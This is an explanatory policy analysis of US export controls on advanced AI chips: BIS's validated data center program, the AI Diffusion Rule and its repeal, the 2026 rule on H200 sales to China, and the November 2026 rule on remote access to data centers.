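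## Approving the data center: validated end users and the AI Diffusion Rule

A chip seller can rarely predict who will be using a foreign data center in two years, but the operator will know who its users are at that point. In October 2024, BIS began offering to approve data center operators in advance. An operator that let the US government review its security plans and customer list and inspect its premises could then receive chips without a license for each shipment. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule made this kind of approval the main way to build large clusters in most of the world. Although BIS never enforced the rule, its limits specified how much computing power the US government was willing to allow in other countries.

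### What an operator had to show

BIS already had a list of "validated end users", companies in China and India that could receive certain goods without individual licenses. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) opened a similar list to data centers in countries where advanced chips required an export license, except countries under a US arms embargo. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS reasoned that a data center would meet strict requirements once, at the start, and its suppliers would avoid a series of separate license applications.

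Suppose a cloud company in Abu Dhabi wanted 5,000 H100s in late 2024. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was on the license list, so the company could apply to become a validated end user. It would have to give BIS:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this, and any business ties to organizations on US restricted lists
- its physical security, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and its rules on which employees could reach the machines
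- its cybersecurity plan, including how it kept logs, checked the identity of its tenants and investigated incidents
- an estimate of how much computing power each use required
- its network design and suppliers, with a plan for keeping out prohibited equipment

Officials can use the estimate of computing power to check a customer's stated use. If a customer claims to run a bank's chatbot but rents 4,000 chips, an official can ask why it needs so many.

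A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would decide whether to approve a data center, and could attach conditions. One of BIS's examples was a promise by the operator not to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies or countries of concern. The operator had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. Twice a year it had to report which chips it had, how it was using them, who its customers were, and what those customers were doing. It could move the chips only to another of its own approved sites, and BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

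The company in Abu Dhabi also needed the UAE government to assure the Commerce and State departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. The committee would also consider the UAE's own export controls and whether the country followed the rules of the international export control groups. An operator with excellent security could therefore be denied approval because of its government.

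This arrangement deals with the main weakness of a test applied at the time of sale, because BIS would hear about new customers within months from a company that had agreed in advance to answer questions. But the reports come from the operator, and even an inspector who reads the logs may not learn what a customer's encrypted software is computing. Revoking an approval also stops only future shipments, so the chips already in Abu Dhabi would stay there.

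The program was small. BIS expected only ten applications, and most countries did not yet need a license for the chips at all.

### Three groups of countries

That changed, on paper, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply. How easily a buyer could avoid or satisfy the requirement depended on where it and its parent company were located.

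The easiest terms went to 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A company based in one of these countries, with no parent outside the group, could use a license exception if it signed a certification. BIS said it had chosen places where the government had acted to prevent diversion and where companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. An official can check the first criterion against a country's laws, but the second is largely a political judgment. The other 17 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, were excluded.

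For China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS kept its existing strict rules. Everyone else, from Switzerland and India to Malaysia and the UAE, faced limits on quantity. BIS expressed these in TPP, and the H100's TPP of 15,832 converts them into chips. For one country's licensed imports, for example:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
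| Small orders, per buyer per year, no license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips in one country, total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same, with host-government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One national validated end user in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
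| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

The results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably chose numbers of H100s first and calculated the TPP limits from them. Newer chips would have used up the limits faster. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems has a TPP of about 60,000, so a country's limit of 790 million would have covered only about 13,000 of them.

The country limit applied to the chips installed at a given time, so servers that broke or were resold abroad no longer counted. BIS would presumptively approve applications until a country reached its limit, and refuse them after that. Each application needed a real purchase order, and licenses would normally last a year, which would have made it harder for one company to reserve most of a country's allowance without using it.

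The exception for small orders could have let many chips into one country without a license, because the limit of 1,700 H100s applied to each buyer and BIS counted only licensed chips toward the country's total. Thirty separate companies in Malaysia, for example, could have bought about 51,000 H100s in a single year, more than the country's three-year limit. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, and sellers had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, so BIS might have noticed the pattern. But a smuggler willing to set up thirty companies would probably also have been willing to falsify the certificates.

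### Universal and national approval

A company that wanted a larger cluster outside the allied group could become a validated end user. BIS split the 2024 program in two for this purpose.

Universal approval would have let companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies build anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as long as they gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. It had no fixed ceiling, but it limited how a company could distribute its computing power. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 (25%) outside the United States and the 18 allies, with no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one of those countries. A Japanese company would not have had to keep half its chips at home, but the 25% and 7% limits would still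 have applied.

Companies from nearly everywhere else could seek national approval, one country at a time, subject to the limits in the table. The limits rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS had estimated how big a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and it set the limits to trail that estimate by about 12 months.

Several validated companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance, and their chips did not count toward the country's limit. Two approved Polish companies could together have had 200,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2025, four times the country limit. The country limits applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted, although people often described them as caps on whole countries. BIS said it wanted the limits to push companies to apply for approval.

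Even the license exception for allies had a condition on use. To get chips under it, a company had to promise not to rent a customer from outside the group enough computing power to train the largest models, unless BIS agreed. The promise covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, more than BIS thought any openly published model had used at the time. BIS had therefore written a limit on remote access nearly two years before its November 2026 rule.

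### Assurances from the host government

A country outside the allied group could get up to double its chip limit if its government promised to protect the chips in ways that suited American security interests. BIS would then add the country to a published list. A company that wanted more chips than the limit allowed could name officials in its own government for BIS to talk to, which gave local cloud companies a reason to lobby for an agreement.

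This was a much softer comparable-law condition than the one in the moratorium bill. A government that promised nothing could still have had about 50,000 licensed H100s in its country, while the bill would allow none for AI at scale. The assurances concerned only the security of the chips, and ministers can often give such assurances by signing an agreement, without their parliament's approval.

The standard was the weak point because BIS did not define which assurances it would consider appropriate, and "up to 100%" left it free to grant less. A government could not have known in advance what it would receive in return for its assurances.

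### Was it worth the trouble?

Under the next administration, BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to stifle American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The criticism of its complexity seems fair. An American seller shipping to an ally had to collect a certificate from the buyer and give written notice with each delivery. Once the buyer had received the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s, the certificate also had to go to BIS. If one company owned the chips in a data center and another ran them, both had to be validated.

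According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risk, the administration also said that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The division was especially awkward inside the EU. European law lets goods move freely from Germany to Poland, but the United States would have treated a server sent between them as a reexport to a country with a limit.

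Microsoft argued in early 2025 that countries facing limits would turn to Chinese suppliers. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, goes further, saying the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. The limits never applied, so nobody can measure how many sales U.S. suppliers would have lost. The prospect of limits could still have affected purchases, because a company planning a data center for 2027 has to choose its supplier well before then. But the limits would have most affected buyers planning very large clusters, who could have switched to a Chinese supplier only if it had enough good chips to spare.

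BIS defended the rule mainly by citing the risks of very large clusters. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy them anywhere in seconds, and BIS thought there was some risk of this even in allied countries with good export controls. It therefore also required licenses for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, with exceptions for allies. Keeping the biggest clusters in trusted places would make theft harder and let governments learn about each generation of models before it spread. BIS put no new restrictions on using the models over the internet, so people everywhere could continue to do so.

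This is a good argument for inspecting large data centers but a weaker one for the country limits, because a country's total number of chips doesn't show whether a particular building is secure. A badly guarded cluster of 10,000 chips would have been within Portugal's limit, and a well-guarded one could have been refused if the limit had already been used up. The best case for the limits is that they gave operators a reason to accept inspections, but BIS could have achieved much of that by requiring validation for data centers above a certain size in every country. The plan also depended on a three-year forecast of how many chips frontier training would need. If developers found ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, clusters that BIS considered a year behind would catch up.

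### Deals with the Gulf states

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and later replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told his enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to begin a tour that included negotiations over chips.

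That week the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and American companies would operate data centers there. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. It also promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Even if they were only H100s, each year's imports would be ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year limit on licensed chips.

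The promise about regulations closely resembles the host-government assurances, but the promise about investment is a different kind of condition because investing in a data center in Texas does nothing to stop chips from being diverted from Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The next day, Commerce approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each approval comes to 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the old country limit and above the 1.58 billion TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a national validated end user by the end of 2025. Microsoft had obtained licenses that autumn for its own data centers in the UAE, for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips,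 or roughly 19,000 H100s.

Commerce said that G42 and Humain had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor, but its announcement did not specify them. The requirements may well be stricter than those of the 2024 program, but outsiders cannot tell. A government in Kazakhstan or Vietnam that wanted the same treatment would have no published requirements to follow. Bargaining with one country at a time lets American negotiators ask for more from a buyer that wants more, but it also makes it easier for a buyer to win approval with money or political favors.

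### From a press release to a repeal

The May 2025 announcement left the entire AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations. Commerce published two versions of the announcement, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked about this, Commerce explained that it had only begun the process. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. Companies therefore had to plan for 18 months around licenses and limits that were law but that the government had promised not to enforce.

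In late February 2026 BIS sent the promised replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the Office of Management and Budget for review before publication, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had said earlier that it wanted to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and set up a more streamlined system. It eventually carried out the repeal through a separate rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. That rule has no worldwide tiers or national quantity limits, but it adds the license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries.

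BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule and the AI Diffusion Rule's license exception for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the exception lets private companies outside China and the other embargoed places receive chips to develop, produce or store advanced computing products, but not to train AI models. A factory that assembles servers in Thailand could use it, as long as the finished machines go to permitted customers and the exporter keeps a record of the chips going in and out.

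The controls on model weights are gone, and so are the exceptions for allies and small orders. Gayed says in one place that BIS removed the whole framework for validated data centers, and in another that it removed the program's caps. If BIS removed only the caps, an operator in Riyadh could still apply for approval in advance and accept inspections in return. If BIS removed the program too, the operator's suppliers would again need a license for each sale, and BIS would set the conditions in each license.

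## The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China

While BIS was leaving the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, it relaxed its controls on sales to China itself. Since October 2023, it had presumptively refused licenses to export chips to China if they were as powerful as Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Late in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

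On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. To qualify for this review, a seller must certify facts about the chips, its American customers and the Chinese buyer.

### Two performance limits

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 does calculations at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. The manufacturers' published specifications give these results:

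| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB300 (each GPU) | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, so BIS may well have drawn the limit around it.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules, shows why TPP is not enough. It has about 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip running a language model typically has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, an H200 serving one user can read them at most 48 times a second (4,800 ÷ 100) and an H20 at most 40, however fast either chip calculates.

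BIS limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. A company therefore cannot design a new chip for China just under the limits and ask for the easier review.

The policy also covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment from there straight to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. The chips have to enter the United States first, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them. Trump had wanted the Treasury to get 25% of each sale, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

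### Conditions BIS can check before shipment

The seller must show that its exports to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. BIS can look for delays in the seller's order book, and customers would complain about them. The capacity condition is harder to check because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes. Unless TSMC has spare capacity, an H200 made for China could take the place of a Blackwell chip for an American company. BIS would have to judge what the factory would have made instead, relying heavily on Nvidia's account.

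There is also a volume cap. Exports of a product to China and Macau may be no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product. BIS counts chips in its explanation of the rule and TPP in the regulation itself, but the two methods give the same answer for a single model. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China:

500,000 × 15,832 = about 7.9 billion TPP

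That is ten times as much licensed computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed in Portugal over three years. The cap is also looser than it looks, because it counts all American sales since the product first shipped. As American buyers move on to newer chips, Nvidia could send most of its new H200s to China and still be under the cap. BIS can at least use sales records and export filings to check whether exports are within the limit.

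Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform no better than the seller stated. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses. It must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. These tests should catch a seller that ships a faster chip as an H200, but they don't show how the buyer will use the chips.

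### Conditions that depend on the buyer

The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, military intelligence or weapons purposes. It must also describe to BIS how the buyer will check its customers, so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips over the internet.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller has to verify two further commitments about AI models trained on the chips. The buyer must not pass a model's weights to anyone not named in the license unless BIS agrees, and it must not give prohibited users remote access to the model.

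These commitments could be very demanding. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, which anyone, including a military laboratory, can download. Read literally, the rule would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. Alibaba would also have to keep military users off any public chatbot that ran the model, which it could hardly do if they signed up as ordinary customers.

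The seller must describe the physical security at the buyer's site, but BIS set no minimum standard for it. The seller must also list any intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be most of its customers. The seller has to name only users the buyer already plans to serve, and being listed does not disqualify them. A customer from Myanmar does not have to be listed, although Myanmar is in Country Group D:5.

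BIS can read all of this before it grants a license, but any breach would happen later, inside a Chinese data center. The operator would usually be the first to know, and it would have little reason to report itself. Chinese law also restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies. Nvidia might notice a breach when it serviced the machines, and American officials could inspect them only if the Chinese government cooperated.

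BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But unlike the 2024 validated end user program for data centers in friendlier countries, the rule does not require on-site reviews or regular reports after delivery. BIS could add such requirements to individual licenses. If it discovered a breach, it could refuse further licenses or put the company on the Entity List, but the chips would still be in China.

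BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. It will therefore consider an application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou on its merits, but will presumptively refuse one for Alibaba in Frankfurt. An American inspector would be much more likely to get into the Frankfurt site.

### Few chips reached the mainland

By May 2026 the United States had licensed H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers had licenses by mid-July, but deliveries were still negligible.

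The Chinese government was the main obstacle, because its economic planning agency has to approve every purchase. In July, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, according to reporting cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The government might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. By August 19, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The government wanted buyers to keep most of their remaining allowance in Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware said could not power that many chips.

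Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under American law the chips had already reached China, although Beijing was still deciding whether to let them into the mainland.

The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200-generation products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been at most $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 normally costs. Nvidia probably still owned most of the chips, or the estimate is too high.

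On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. AsiaOne reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Weak demand is unlikely to explain why so few licensed H200s have reached Chinese data centers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, AsiaOne reported. Because so few licensed H200s have arrived, there is little evidence yet on whether the conditions for buyers work.

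### The case for selling, and the case against

BIS presented the rule as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. It wrote that the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect the supply of chips to American users. This reasoning explains the limits on sales better than the decision to allow them.

The change had other motives too. It followed trade negotiations with Beijing, and the tariff brings in money. In 2025, when the administration was allowing sales of the weaker H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued that the United States should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to take the possibility of dependence seriously, since it has held back chips that Chinese companies want. If it keeps doing so, the sales will create little dependence.

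Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and said they would go to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. The rule already excludes military users, so the disagreement is over whether a large Chinese technology company can be trusted to keep them out. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a label Tencent disputes. The listing does not by itself block exports.

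Mast's argument is strongest on enforcement. The administration is relying on Chinese cloud companies to turn away their own country's military, and BIS has few ways to check whether they do. But a company's ties to the military do not show how it would use a particular batch of chips, and most of Alibaba's and Tencent's computing serves ordinary customers.

### The GAIN AI Act

Before BIS wrote the rule, Congress had considered its own protection for American buyers, the GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

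A month later, BIS included a similar condition in the January rule, that exports must not delay American orders. BIS can change its own rule without asking Congress, which it could not do with a statute. The GAIN AI Act is not among the three chip bills in the 2026 defense bill.

### The AI Overwatch Act

One of those three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, has changed a great deal since it was introduced in the House in December 2025. Mast's committee approved it in January 2026, soon after BIS issued the H200 rule. That version covered chips more powerful than the H20, including the H200. It would have canceled existing licenses and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy, after which Congress would have had 30 days to review each approval. As a concession to American companies, it would have let them operate restricted chips in friendly countries without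 certain licenses if they kept ownership and met security and audit requirements.

The version in the defense bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so its sales could continue, but Congress would have 30 days to block a license, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

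In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support in Congress grew in early December, when senators questioned Huang about whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China. Just before that hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bills. On December 9, The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days, but it was not yet law.

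The Blackwell ban would have little immediate effect on what BIS approves, because Blackwell chips exceed the January limits and already face a presumption of denial. It would mainly stop the president from allowing their sale as he did with the H200. The 30-day review would give Congress limited power to block a license, because Congress would generally have to pass a law to do so, and the president could veto it.

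## The November 2026 rule on remote access to data centers

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. An Indonesian company, for example, could import servers with these chips, install them in its data center and let a developer in Shanghai use them over the internet. On November 19, 2026, BIS restricted this practice with a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

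### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This follows from the definition of an export as the shipment or transmission of an item. A developer in Shanghai who rents a server in Jakarta sends it data and gets back results, but the server stays in Jakarta. Similarly, BIS allowed people abroad to use a controlled program on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

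The opinions began to matter for AI in October 2022, when BIS restricted the chips themselves. *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud* (Williams, 2026) describes a deal involving INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, and about $100 million worth of Nvidia GB200 racks in Indonesia. At roughly $3 million for a rack of 72 chips, that is about 2,400 chips. The headquarters rule of 2023 would have covered a sale to INF Tech, but not a sale to an Indonesian company that rented the chips to INF Tech. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

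The House of Representatives tried to close the gap by changing the statute. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a license to use an item over a network if that use could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

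The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and by mid-November it had passed only the House. The sponsors of a Senate version are Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The think tank IAPS supports the legislation but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. Both versions will expire with this Congress in early January.

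### Controlling the chips because of the service

BIS acted without the new law by using its existing power over server shipments. Section 744.24 requires a license to ship a server because of the planned rental, but it does not make the rental itself an export. Wiley's alert concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it.

This approach works only if there is a shipment or transfer to control. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia appears to be outside the rule, because the chips never leave the United States and the term "in-country transfer" covers only transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that rental. Until a law or rule does, a Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia could look for replacements in an American data center. BIS says it wants to limit these companies' access to computing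 power, but they would get the same access from Virginia as from Malaysia, although American officials could inspect the Virginia site more easily.

### What triggers the license requirement

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List and the computers in entry 4A090. It also covers related software and technology, as well as products that BIS lists elsewhere, such as encryption equipment, if they contain chips that meet the same thresholds. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately, although AI chips need it.

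The supplier must have knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the items will go into a data center of the kind BIS describes. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally.

For the rule to apply, the data center must provide "direct or indirect access" to computing power, "to or for" a restricted company. If a Singaporean reseller rents 1,000 H100s from a German operator and then rents them to a developer in Beijing, the developer has indirect access, and the operator cannot avoid the rule by pointing out that its own customer is Singaporean. The word "for" probably also covers an operator whose own engineers train a model that a Chinese company has ordered. It is less clear whether a Chinese company gets indirect access to computing power when it pays a foreign AI company for answers from a finished model.

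A restricted company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, the same definition as in the headquarters rule. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary is therefore restricted, but a French company's Shanghai office is not.

BIS considers more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to be a significant volume of computing power. It is unclear whether different customers' computing power must be added together. In explaining the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 500 H100s from one data center, a cautious supplier would add them together, since each would have about 7.9 million TPP but their total would be 15.8 million.

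BIS will review applications for remote access case by case. That is more lenient than its policy on sales, under which BIS presumptively refuses to let a Chinese company's German subsidiary buy even a few H100s. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back chips the tenant owns. It also means that a Chinese company could get approval to rent Blackwell chips that it would almost certainly not get a license to buy.

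The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies like ByteDance, which needs a lot of computing power to choose videos. But a company could use the same chips to rank videos and, later that day, to train a language model, and an outside supplier would have trouble detecting the switch.

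### How much hardware is 12,000,000 TPP?

The number of chips that exceeds the threshold depends on the model. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips

They fit in 95 eight-chip servers. The table gives the same calculation for one older and two newer Nvidia chips, using approximate power figures.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Power at full load, before cooling |
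|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 2 megawatts |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1 megawatt |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | 301 | 0.5 megawatts |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 201 | 0.4 megawatts |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a customer would exceed the threshold with its third rack. The INF Tech deal, at about 96 million TPP, would have been eight times the threshold.

With an allowance for cooling, the 758 H100s need about 1.3 megawatts, a fifteenth of the moratorium bill's 20-megawatt threshold. The GB300s need about half a megawatt, or roughly a fortieth. The bill also counts the capacity of the whole site, while BIS counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use. A 100-megawatt data center that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company is therefore below the BIS threshold, while a 2-megawatt data center that rents all its 1,000 H100s to such a company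 is above it.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much hardware a customer can use at once, not the total amount of work it can do. On a literal reading, renting 800 H100s for an hour exceeds it, but renting 700 for a year does not. A year is long enough to train a serious model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips:

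2,800,000 ÷ 757 = about 3,700 hours, or five months

A customer just below the threshold could therefore repeat that training run within half a year. It would still be far behind companies with tens of thousands of newer chips, so the rule could slow a frontier developer without preventing a patient one from training a useful model.

### Two sites and one Chinese customer

Suppose a German operator has data centers in Frankfurt and Berlin, and one Chinese AI developer rents 500 H100s in each. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but BIS counts them together if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster says these are sites that pool resources, share work and copy data so that they run as one system, and that a digital connection is enough to link them. If the operator's software moves the developer's jobs between the two sites, the total is 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, and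 the operator's suppliers need licenses.

The requirement could also affect the operator's other customers. Suppose the operator orders another 200 H100s for a German insurance company and plans to install them in Frankfurt. The test is whether the new chips will be used in a data center that provides significant computing power to restricted companies, and the Frankfurt site is now part of one. Under a literal reading, the order needs a license even though no Chinese company will use these chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest. This might avoid the problem if those customers are served from a site that is not linked to the others.

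The linking test is stricter than BIS's supercomputer rule, which does not treat machines connected over long distances through the internet as one supercomputer. But the developer could still write its own software to divide work between two sites that the operator ran independently, and it is doubtful whether that would make them linked data centers.

The test also does little to restrict a customer that uses many operators. If the developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, it would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold, without any operator exceeding it. Training one large model across ten companies' data centers would be slow and awkward, but the developer could run a finished model for customers without this difficulty because each site could answer requests independently.

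### When the customers change

An operator can become subject to the rule without buying anything. If the Chinese developer starts with 400 H100s in Frankfurt and asks for 800 a year later, the increase takes the data center above the threshold. BIS treats the increase as an in-country transfer, and the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must first get a license.

A takeover could have the same effect. A French company that rents 1,000 H100s is an unrestricted customer until a Chinese company buys it. After that, its ultimate parent is in a D:5 country, even if its staff, work and rental contract stay the same. BIS expects data centers to investigate customers' direct and indirect owners, and an operator would have to keep doing so throughout the contract.

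The control has no de minimis exemption, so it can also apply to the resale of foreign systems with few American parts. Someone who resells a $1 million Japanese computing system containing one $30,000 American accelerator card needs a license if they know it will go into a data center of the prohibited kind. This matters less for chips like the H100, because the foreign direct product rule usually covers them anyway.

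A data center that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if it wants to continue. The license must be issued by that date, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. The stated penalty is that the data center may "face future export restrictions", which could be severe for a company that needs new chips every year but much less so for one that already has all the hardware it wants. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have separate, conditional protection for 30 days.

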